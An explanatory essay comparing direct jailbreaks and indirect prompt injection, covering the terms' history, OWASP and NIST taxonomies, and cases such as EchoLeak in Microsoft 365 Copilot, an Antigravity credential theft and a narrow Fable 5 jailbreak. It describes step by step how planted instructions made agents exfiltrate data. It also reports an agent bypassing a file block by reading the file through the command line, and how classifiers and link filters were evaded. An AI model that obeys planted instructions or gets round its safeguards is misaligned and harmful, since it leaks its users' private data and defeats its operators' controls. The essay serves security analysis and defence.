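# Direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection compared as security risks

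## Two kinds of attack on a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do assistants that sort email, browse the web or write code. The companies that build these models try to stop them from producing certain things, and people who use an assistant expect it to work only for its owner. In a direct jailbreak, a user gets around the company's restrictions, while in an indirect prompt injection, a stranger makes someone else's assistant act against its owner's interests. Security specialists disagree about which attack deserves more money and attention, partly because "prompt injection" has no settled meaning.

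### One stream of text

Both attacks exploit the way an application feeds text to a model. For example, a company that runs a calendar assistant writes standing instructions for it (the system prompt), and a user types a request. To answer the request, the assistant fetches calendar entries, some of which other people wrote. Software then joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes, with special markers that label each part as system instructions, user request or tool output. The model computes its reply from the whole sequence.

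Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model's architecture doesn't separate them, and it processes a command in a fetched email with the same computation as a command from the user. Training can make a model favour some parts of the sequence, but it can't guarantee that the model will always do so.

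Agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line, are more exposed to indirect prompt injection. An agent works in a loop: the model selects a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses the longer input to select the next step. Anyone who can write text that the agent fetches can therefore add to the input it uses to choose its actions.

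### The attacks

In a direct jailbreak, a user writes input that gets a model to produce output, or do work, that its developer has forbidden. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but answer when the user asks again as part of a role-play. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) illustrates this with the well-known "DAN" prompt (for "Do Anything Now"), which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. A jailbreak gets past the developer's safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop forbidden output, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts for abuse, or running a classifier (a smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful).

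In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a message from a stranger tells the assistant to forward her client files to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it uses the mail tool to send the files, and the accountant may see only a summary. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for moving private data to a place the attacker can read. This attack requires a system that holds private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta in *Prompt injection*, a long-running series of blog posts.

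An injection can also do harm without such tools. In an example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the attacker posts the instructions on a web forum. When somebody asks a model to summarise the discussion, the summary directs them to a phishing site.

Direct prompt injection falls between these two. In this attack, a user's input overrides the instructions of the application they are using. For example, a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's own products and never to offer more than ten per cent off, and a customer types something that gets the chatbot to ignore those instructions and promise half price. Model developers don't forbid promising half price, so this is an injection and not a jailbreak. An attack can also be both. Learn Prompting describes a website that recommends books based on a visitor's description of their personality. A visitor who types in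 an order to write a threat against the president overrides the site's instructions and, if the model complies, also obtains output that its developer forbids.

| | Direct jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | A third party with no part in the conversation |
| Who suffers | Mostly people outside the conversation, if anyone | Mostly the organisation that runs the application | The user, or the organisation whose data and accounts the system can reach |
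| Whose rule the attack breaks | The model developer's | The application's operator's | The user's own instructions, and usually the operator's too |
| What the attacker controls | Everything the user types | Everything the user types | One piece of content that the system may or may not fetch |

A jailbreak usually causes harm only if the user goes on to use what the model gave them. In the accountant's case, the harm is complete once the email has been sent.

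The rules also differ in kind. A jailbreak produces something that the developer would rather no user had, whereas in a prompt injection the action is an attack because of who asked for it. Forwarding files is ordinary work for an email assistant, and would have been proper if the accountant had asked for it. AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, includes a check based on this fact, in which researchers give the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had set it, to find out whether the agent can carry it out at all.

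A jailbreaker sees every reply and can try again with a better prompt. An attacker using indirect injection needs only write access to something the system will fetch, but controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt, and often can't see how the model responds. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows exactly which task the user will set from one who must find wording that works for any task. The methods used in jailbreaking and injection still overlap a good deal. Hofer and colleagues were able to adapt two automated jailbreaking techniques to injection because both attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions regardless of their source.

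### Where the names came from

"Jailbreak" is an older word that phone owners used for removing a manufacturer's limits on a device. "Prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside publicised examples from his experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 in which typed text overrode an application's instructions. Willison wrote about them a day later and named the attack. A company called Preamble had independently found the same weakness but, according to Learn Prompting, did not publicise its findings at first.

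Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. If a careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Both attacks work because trusted commands are mixed with untrusted text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no clean equivalent. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, the security non-profit OWASP makes this point in its current guidance.

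In those early months the attacker was the user. One of Willison's first posts on the subject describes a system "subverted by a user injecting malicious input", which is now called direct prompt injection. In 2023, Kai Greshake and co-authors published the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content such as a web page or an email. From then on, the term "prompt injection" also covered attacks on the user.

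People also began to use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks. On 5 March 2024, Willison published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", which opened with the complaint that he kept seeing people use one term when they meant the other (Willison, 2024). Even Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting and organised HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking language models, admitted in December 2024 that he had long thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection. He had looked for clear, agreed definitions when he wrote the competition's paper and found none. An exchange on X with Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind.

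In his revised definitions, Schulhoff reserves "jailbreaking" for cases with no developer instructions to override. This makes the term hard to apply to consumer chatbots, which commonly have a system prompt from the company that runs them. It is safer to classify an attack by whose prohibition the user has bypassed.

### What the official lists count

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of software risks that auditors and corporate buyers treat as a baseline. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of its list for language model applications. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry in the previous edition, called jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. According to Respan, it classifies jailbreaking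 more specifically, as a subset of direct prompt injection that aims to make the model violate its safety protocols.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides these attacks differently. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers "direct prompting attacks" and indirect prompt injection in separate sections. Its index groups attacks on generative AI by what the attacker violates, and gives "prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" different codes. Both appear under availability (stopping a system from working), integrity (making it work wrongly) and privacy. Only "prompt injection" appears under misuse, which Cisco explains as producing output that could harm others, for example by direct prompting that bypasses a model's defences. NIST's index therefore places a jailbreak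 under "prompt injection" and the stranger's email to the accountant under "indirect prompt injection".

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of the NIST document, Willison wrote that the institute had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) place jailbreaking on its own level, between direct and indirect prompt injection. They order the levels by the access an attacker needs, how far the attacked system can act by itself, and how widely the damage spreads. They add that the levels are partly independent and can occur together.

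These differences in definition matter mainly when people count attacks. A log of 100 attacks might contain 70 jailbreaks with no application instructions to override, 20 cases of customers overriding a shop's chatbot without asking for anything the developer forbids, and 10 planted emails. All 100 are prompt injections by OWASP's definition, 90 by NIST's index, which puts the other 10 in a separate category, and 30 by Willison's usage. Each total is correct under its own definition, but a reader can't work out the number of planted emails from any of the totals alone.

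Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list, but it would have missed the top ten on the raw number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that OWASP tested its experts' opinion against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Respan reports that OWASP used 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough information to classify, and gave this record one quarter of the weight and the community's vote three quarters. OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

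That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had bothered so far or if incidents were recorded under other headings. The list has entries for the disclosure of sensitive information and for "excessive agency", which covers damaging actions by a model whatever the cause. The theft of the accountant's files could plausibly go under either. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, and some of the most serious injections may belong there. Prompt injection's first place is weak evidence for ranking either attack above the other, because a vote for it may come from an engineer worried about poisoned web pages or from one worried about rude chatbots.

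### Who is involved, and what there is to compare

Either attack can involve up to four parties. The vendor develops the model or sells the finished AI product. Often one company does both, but a small firm may sell an email assistant that runs on another company's model. It then matters which of the two could have prevented the harm. The deployer is the organisation that puts a model or product to use with its own data, tools and users, such as the shop with the chatbot or the accountant's firm. The user gives the system its task, and a third party is anyone else. Third parties carry out indirect injections, but in jailbreaks they are more likely to be victims, for example by receiving a fraudulent letter that the model should have refused to write.

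A comparison has to establish how often each attack happens, how severe it is, who is harmed and who could prevent it. Frequency is hard to establish even when the terms are clearly defined. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. Neither figure measures how many people attempt the attack.

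The severity of a jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. Instructions that anyone can find in a library give very little uplift. The severity of an indirect injection depends mainly on what the system can reach, so a planted sentence that is harmless in one office may be ruinous in another. Neither measure captures who bears the harm, which also matters because the accountant broke no rule and did not know that an attack was under way.

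Preventing the two attacks also falls to different parties. OWASP's 2025 entry classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection but recommends separate remedies. Application developers can reduce injection through system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A shop that rents its model from another company can't make those updates, but it does decide which customer records the chatbot can open.

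## The case for putting indirect prompt injection first

Simon Willison, the best-known proponent of this view, co-created the Django web framework and worked on web security before turning to language models. He treats a planted instruction as an application vulnerability and judges it by what an outsider could steal. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, looks for such vulnerabilities in commercial AI products and reports them to the vendors. The view has its starting point in 2023, when Greshake and co-authors showed that an attacker could steer a chatbot without typing into it.

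People who put indirect prompt injection first argue that its victims have done nothing wrong and don't know about the attack, that one planted text can reach many victims, that the damage grows with the access people give their agents, and that most jailbreaks embarrass the vendor without injuring anyone.

### Moderation and security

In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, a late 2023 interview, Willison explained why he ranks jailbreaks lower. The interviewer, Kate Holterhoff, raised the "common mistake of confusing safety and moderation" with security. She used moderation to mean not letting the model say bad things, and security to mean not letting an attack make it leak private data or misuse its tools. Willison illustrated the distinction with a lecturer who wants a racist poem to show how bad such poems are. People can disagree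 about whether a model should write it, but even if you want the poem, he said, "you still don't want that model to give your private data to anyone".

In his account, a moderation failure does limited damage. If he tricked ChatGPT into giving him a recipe for napalm, the screenshot would embarrass OpenAI, but he could probably have found the recipe without a language model. But when an injection works against a model with access to private data, "that private data is gone now".

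Willison also counts a security defence that stops only 99 per cent of attacks as a failure, because attackers keep trying until something works and can then sell the method or post it for thousands of others to use. If defences against SQL injection had been only that good, he said, criminals would have stolen everyone's data years ago.

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they expect a model that gives out a napalm recipe to embarrass its vendor rather than them. They may then build an assistant that follows instructions from anyone who can email it.

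### The victim, the reach and the access

The accountant from the earlier example only asked for a summary of her email. She might not have spotted the attack even if she had read the message herself, because attackers can hide instructions in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, as Microsoft (2025) notes in describing its own defences. If her assistant can send mail, it might also send phishing links to her colleagues. Those messages would pass the standard checks for forged email because they would come from her account.

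Asking users to take more care seems unfair to the accountant, who would have to judge each email before her assistant read it, even though the assistant is meant to read it for her. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave users such advice when the company launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. He recommended letting the browser's agent use logged-in accounts mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison called decisions of this kind an unfair burden to place on almost any user.

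An attacker can hide instructions in a web page once and affect anyone whose assistant fetches it. This claim about reach goes back to Greshake and co-authors, who used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. In the RedMonk interview, Willison imagined a tent manufacturer hiding text on its website so that shopping assistants would always list its tent first. People had already added lines to their online biographies to get chatbots to call them experts in time travel.

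Jailbreaks can also spread, because anyone can copy one from a forum, but each use requires a person who wants to misuse the model. Instructions injected into a web page about tents can affect people who are only shopping for tents. That reach is still only potential, because the attacker controls neither which assistants fetch the page nor what their users ask for. The argument is also weaker for email, where the attacker has to send a message to each victim.

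The evidence on access is better. Willison accepts that injecting a chatbot with no private data or tools hurts only the person typing. Coding agents can have both. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, using a web page disguised as a technical guide, with instructions hidden in tiny type. Antigravity's settings blocked the agent from opening the file that held the user's cloud credentials, so the agent read the file through the command line and sent the credentials to an outside site. A thief with those credentials could keep using the victim's cloud account long after the agent had finished its task.

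### The lethal trifecta

An injection can steal data only when all three parts of Willison's trifecta are present. If the system reads no untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it holds no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, the model may follow the instructions and gather the files, but the attacker never receives them. Removing any one part therefore prevents the theft, even if the model would follow the attacker's instructions.

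Willison recommends removing the system's ability to send data out, because people usually want the other two parts of the trifecta. An email assistant that can't read private mail, or can't read mail from strangers, isn't much use. But a system may have many ways to send data out. Microsoft lists images, links and tools that publish data, along with covert channels. For example, an agent could reveal a yes or no by whether it uses a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect. Willison adds a route through the user, in which the assistant displays a false error message and asks the person to paste scrambled text into a website, where the attacker unscrambles it. Removing this part of the trifecta requires closing every such channel.

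Blocking external communication also doesn't prevent harm inside the system. Even if the accountant's assistant can't contact the attacker, it might still delete her invoices or change the bank details on a payment. Meta published a broader rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent needs human supervision if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or data, and can either change something or communicate externally.

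Willison welcomed the rule as a fix for his own model, but pointed out that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although it can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without access to one could only change things in a sandbox. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

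### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

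Copilot answers only people inside the organisation, so an outsider couldn't question it directly. The attack instead started with an email to an employee, which needed no attachment. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the organisation's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The researchers wrote a long email covering many everyday office subjects so that Copilot would fetch it in response to many different questions.

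Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, says Copilot scans mail in the background, but in Ravia's account nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attack could steal anything Copilot had brought into the conversation from these sources, as well as the chat history and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

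Microsoft had several defences. A classifier checked for planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it addressed the employee, with no mention of an AI. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing a link. Links can leak data because whoever runs the website sees the whole address that a browser requests, including any data in it.

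At that point an attacker could have stolen data from any employee who clicked the link. The researchers then removed the need for a click by having Copilot put an image in its answer, because browsers load images automatically. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites a browser may load images from, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the address it requested contained the stolen text. The email also got Copilot not to list the email as a source for its answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

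Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. He said the delay was very long for a flaw of this kind. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft said publicly only that it had updated its products and was adding further protections. Reddy and Gujral write, without citing a source, that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. Stripping links and images leaves fewer ways for data to leak out, while excluding external messages keeps their untrusted content away from the model. Neither change makes the model better at ignoring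 planted instructions that reach it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in Spain's official database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had attacked a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows how much an outsider could have taken, but not how often outsiders try. Aim also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells protection against this type of attack.

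Aim's publications are inconsistent about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter Q&A page, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot not to use external email. If that setting would have worked, a careful company could have protected itself, but only by giving up a useful feature to block an attack that nobody had yet described.

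Researchers found similar flaws in Copilot before and after this one. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a case from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reported another flaw, called SearchLeak, which also needed a click. Microsoft says it tries to design its systems so that a successful injection does no damage, rather than relying on blocking every injection. For example, after Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route and some related ones. The Copilot cases suggest that it is hard to find every route for leaking data in a product with so many connected parts.

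### Do people have to choose the risk?

Willison argues that companies now sell products with an assistant's risky access already switched on. This is his answer to the objection that indirect prompt injection threatens only people who give an assistant such access. His running collection of notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several products from 2026 in enough detail to check his claim.

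Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat can draw on memories of a user's past conversations and fetch web pages, which gives it all three parts of the trifecta. To limit how data could leave, Anthropic let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found an exception that let Claude also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul used a series of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

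Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which such an email contained external images that leaked data when the user opened the email. This data could include download links for the user's files.

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering personal ChatGPT accounts an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. Stuckey said it was meant only for people at elevated risk, because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI would have little reason to offer the mode if the defaults already stopped data from being stolen this way.

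So the objection fails for people who use these products as supplied. It is stronger for users who connect extra tools themselves because, as Willison admits, the vendors can't protect them from every combination. But even these users may not realise that two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

But a product can have all three parts and still resist attack. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agent on 72 indirect injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. But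 if the result holds up, it weakens his 2025 claim that an attacker can "easily" trick any agent with the three parts.

### Where the comparison with jailbreaks fails

Willison's claim that jailbreaks do little damage holds for the kinds of cases he had in mind. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear at them, which embarrassed the company but did little other harm. His napalm example also supports the claim, but only because the recipe is available elsewhere. The claim fails when a jailbreak gives someone dangerous help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or when the jailbroken model is an agent that can carry out the harmful task itself. Willison was speaking in 2023, mainly about chatbots that produced text, and developers now put safeguards around capabilities more dangerous than providing a napalm recipe.

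In those cases, the victim's innocence is no reason to put either attack first. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to write a fraudulent letter, and a pensioner sends money because of it. The pensioner is as innocent as the accountant and knows as little about the attack. The accountant can also complain that the product that harmed her was supposed to be working for her. This gives its vendor and her employer a particular duty to protect her, but it doesn't make her loss larger than the pensioner's.

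The 99 per cent standard applies to any attack where a single success is intolerable, including some jailbreaks. A vendor can tolerate an occasional racist poem, but not an occasional jailbreak that helps someone cause mass casualties. Most jailbreaks may well be trivial, as Willison says, but that doesn't show injection should come first if a few jailbreaks could do more damage than the theft of a company's files.

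## The case for putting direct jailbreaks first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model so good at breaking into computer systems that neither company would give the public its full abilities. The public versions have safeguards that block the most dangerous work. People who put direct jailbreaks first argue that only these safeguards keep the public from the full capability, so a user who gets past them gains abilities the developer meant for only a few vetted organisations. This view is clearest in the actions of the developers and of the US government, which forced a model off the market in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak.

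### Whom a jailbreak can hurt, and how badly

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a way into a hospital's network, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. The hospital never used the model and has no contract with its vendor. In the accountant's case, her employer could have limited the damage by giving her assistant less access. The hospital can keep its software up to date, but it can't control what a stranger's model will do.

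The worst case is also larger for direct jailbreaks. An injection against the accountant's assistant exposes her files and perhaps her firm's. Someone who jailbreaks a capable hacking model can use it against any system it is able to break into. If a model could help a person make a biological weapon, the possible victims would far outnumber the firm's clients.

How much harm a jailbreak makes possible depends on its breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks something that is restricted only as a precaution and is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, so whoever has it doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

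*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the DAN prompt as an early universal jailbreak. People could add it to almost any request, including ones about hacking, weapons or sex, and early ChatGPT would answer. Universal jailbreaks of current models take more work, but CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

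So the argument covers broad jailbreaks of models with dangerous abilities. It gives nobody a reason to lose sleep over Willison's racist poem.

### One model, two versions

Anthropic's release of 9 June 2026 is the clearest example, because its two products share one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive ability, and the safeguards must account for that difference because the underlying model is the same.

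Some of those safeguards are classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both need to do. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary has still not reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would annoy customers.

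OpenAI similarly divides access through Daybreak, its programme for approved cyber defenders. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the Daybreak Blue tier offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while the Daybreak Red tier offers models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI built one of the Red models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports August test results in which GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced cyber work, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 per cent for the Blue version.

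Those percentages measure how often a model answers, not how good the answers are. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training, so a person who jailbroke Sol wouldn't necessarily get a model equal to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't differ in this way.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, increased the harm that a direct jailbreak could cause. It is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each stage. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version will review and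 patch code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is working code that demonstrates an attack on a flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that a group of testers would get the most advanced functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue members. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

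Companies don't usually choose to frustrate paying customers, so both developers presumably believe the safeguards hold back something dangerous. But they also profit from a reputation for powerful models, so outside evidence is more valuable here. AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that two models from that April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (an earlier Mythos model), showed some of the largest jumps it had seen.

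### The Fable 5 episode

The US government stepped in three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone about the finding. Kahn adds that it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

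At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving technology to a non-citizen as an export even when that person is in the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9.59 that evening. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

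Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

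The government held that Fable's safeguards had failed in a way that mattered. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report of a jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon, and describes the alleged jailbreak as giving Fable "Mythos-level capabilities". CNAS adds that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If the public had been able to reach those capabilities, an urgent order would have made sense, because each extra day would have given attackers time to use a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release.

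Politics may also have played a part. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic had angered the administration by seeking an outside opinion from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". The directive therefore may not reflect how severe officials thought the jailbreak was.

On 26 June, after talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less guarded version, to a set of government-approved US organisations. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The public still had no access to Fable 5, the guarded version. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

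In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

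### What the bypass unlocked

Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

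Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. Kahn points out that the same process could help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Both points are right. The wording of such a request doesn't show whether the person asking owns the code or plans to attack someone who runs it, so the seriousness of the bypass depends on how much the answer would help an attacker.

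According to Anthropic, the technique gained almost nothing. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but so could all eight other models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable. The technique didn't give access to the ability that made Mythos notable, which Kahn describes as finding several flaws and chaining them together without human help.

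Anthropic stood to benefit from this result and ran the tests itself. Moussouris's agreement makes the result more credible, although Anthropic chose her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper. Their signatures are evidence of how much defenders value the model, but they are little evidence about the jailbreak. Still, Anthropic's specific published comparisons are better evidence than the government's general claim about Mythos-level capabilities.

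Anthropic blocked the technique, but more of defenders' harmless requests are now refused. Moussouris was therefore only partly right when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence.

On 26 June, CNAS still called the jailbreak's severity contested and took no side. It proposed judging any jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it survives long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or repeat it. As Moussouris describes it, the Fable bypass would score low on range of requests and danger of content. Its manual steps suggest a low score on long agentic tasks too. It would score high on availability, because within days anyone could read about the method in the press. But a jailbreak that anyone can copy is alarming only if it unlocks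 something useful. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, builds the same idea into its draft rating scale, which gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it adds nothing to existing tools.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process in which officials reproduce a reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry before choosing a response. The government had no such process in June, and Anthropic published its full comparison only after more than two weeks of disruption.

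### The same help from somewhere else

The main objection to putting jailbreaks first is that a jailbreak gives people no uplift if they can get the same help from a search engine, a weaker model or an open-weight model. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is a special case of this objection.

Someone who wants a napalm recipe can use a search engine instead of a jailbroken model, but a search engine is little help in finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program. It is less obvious how well search engines can replace a model for biology, and researchers have run uplift trials to measure how much the model adds.

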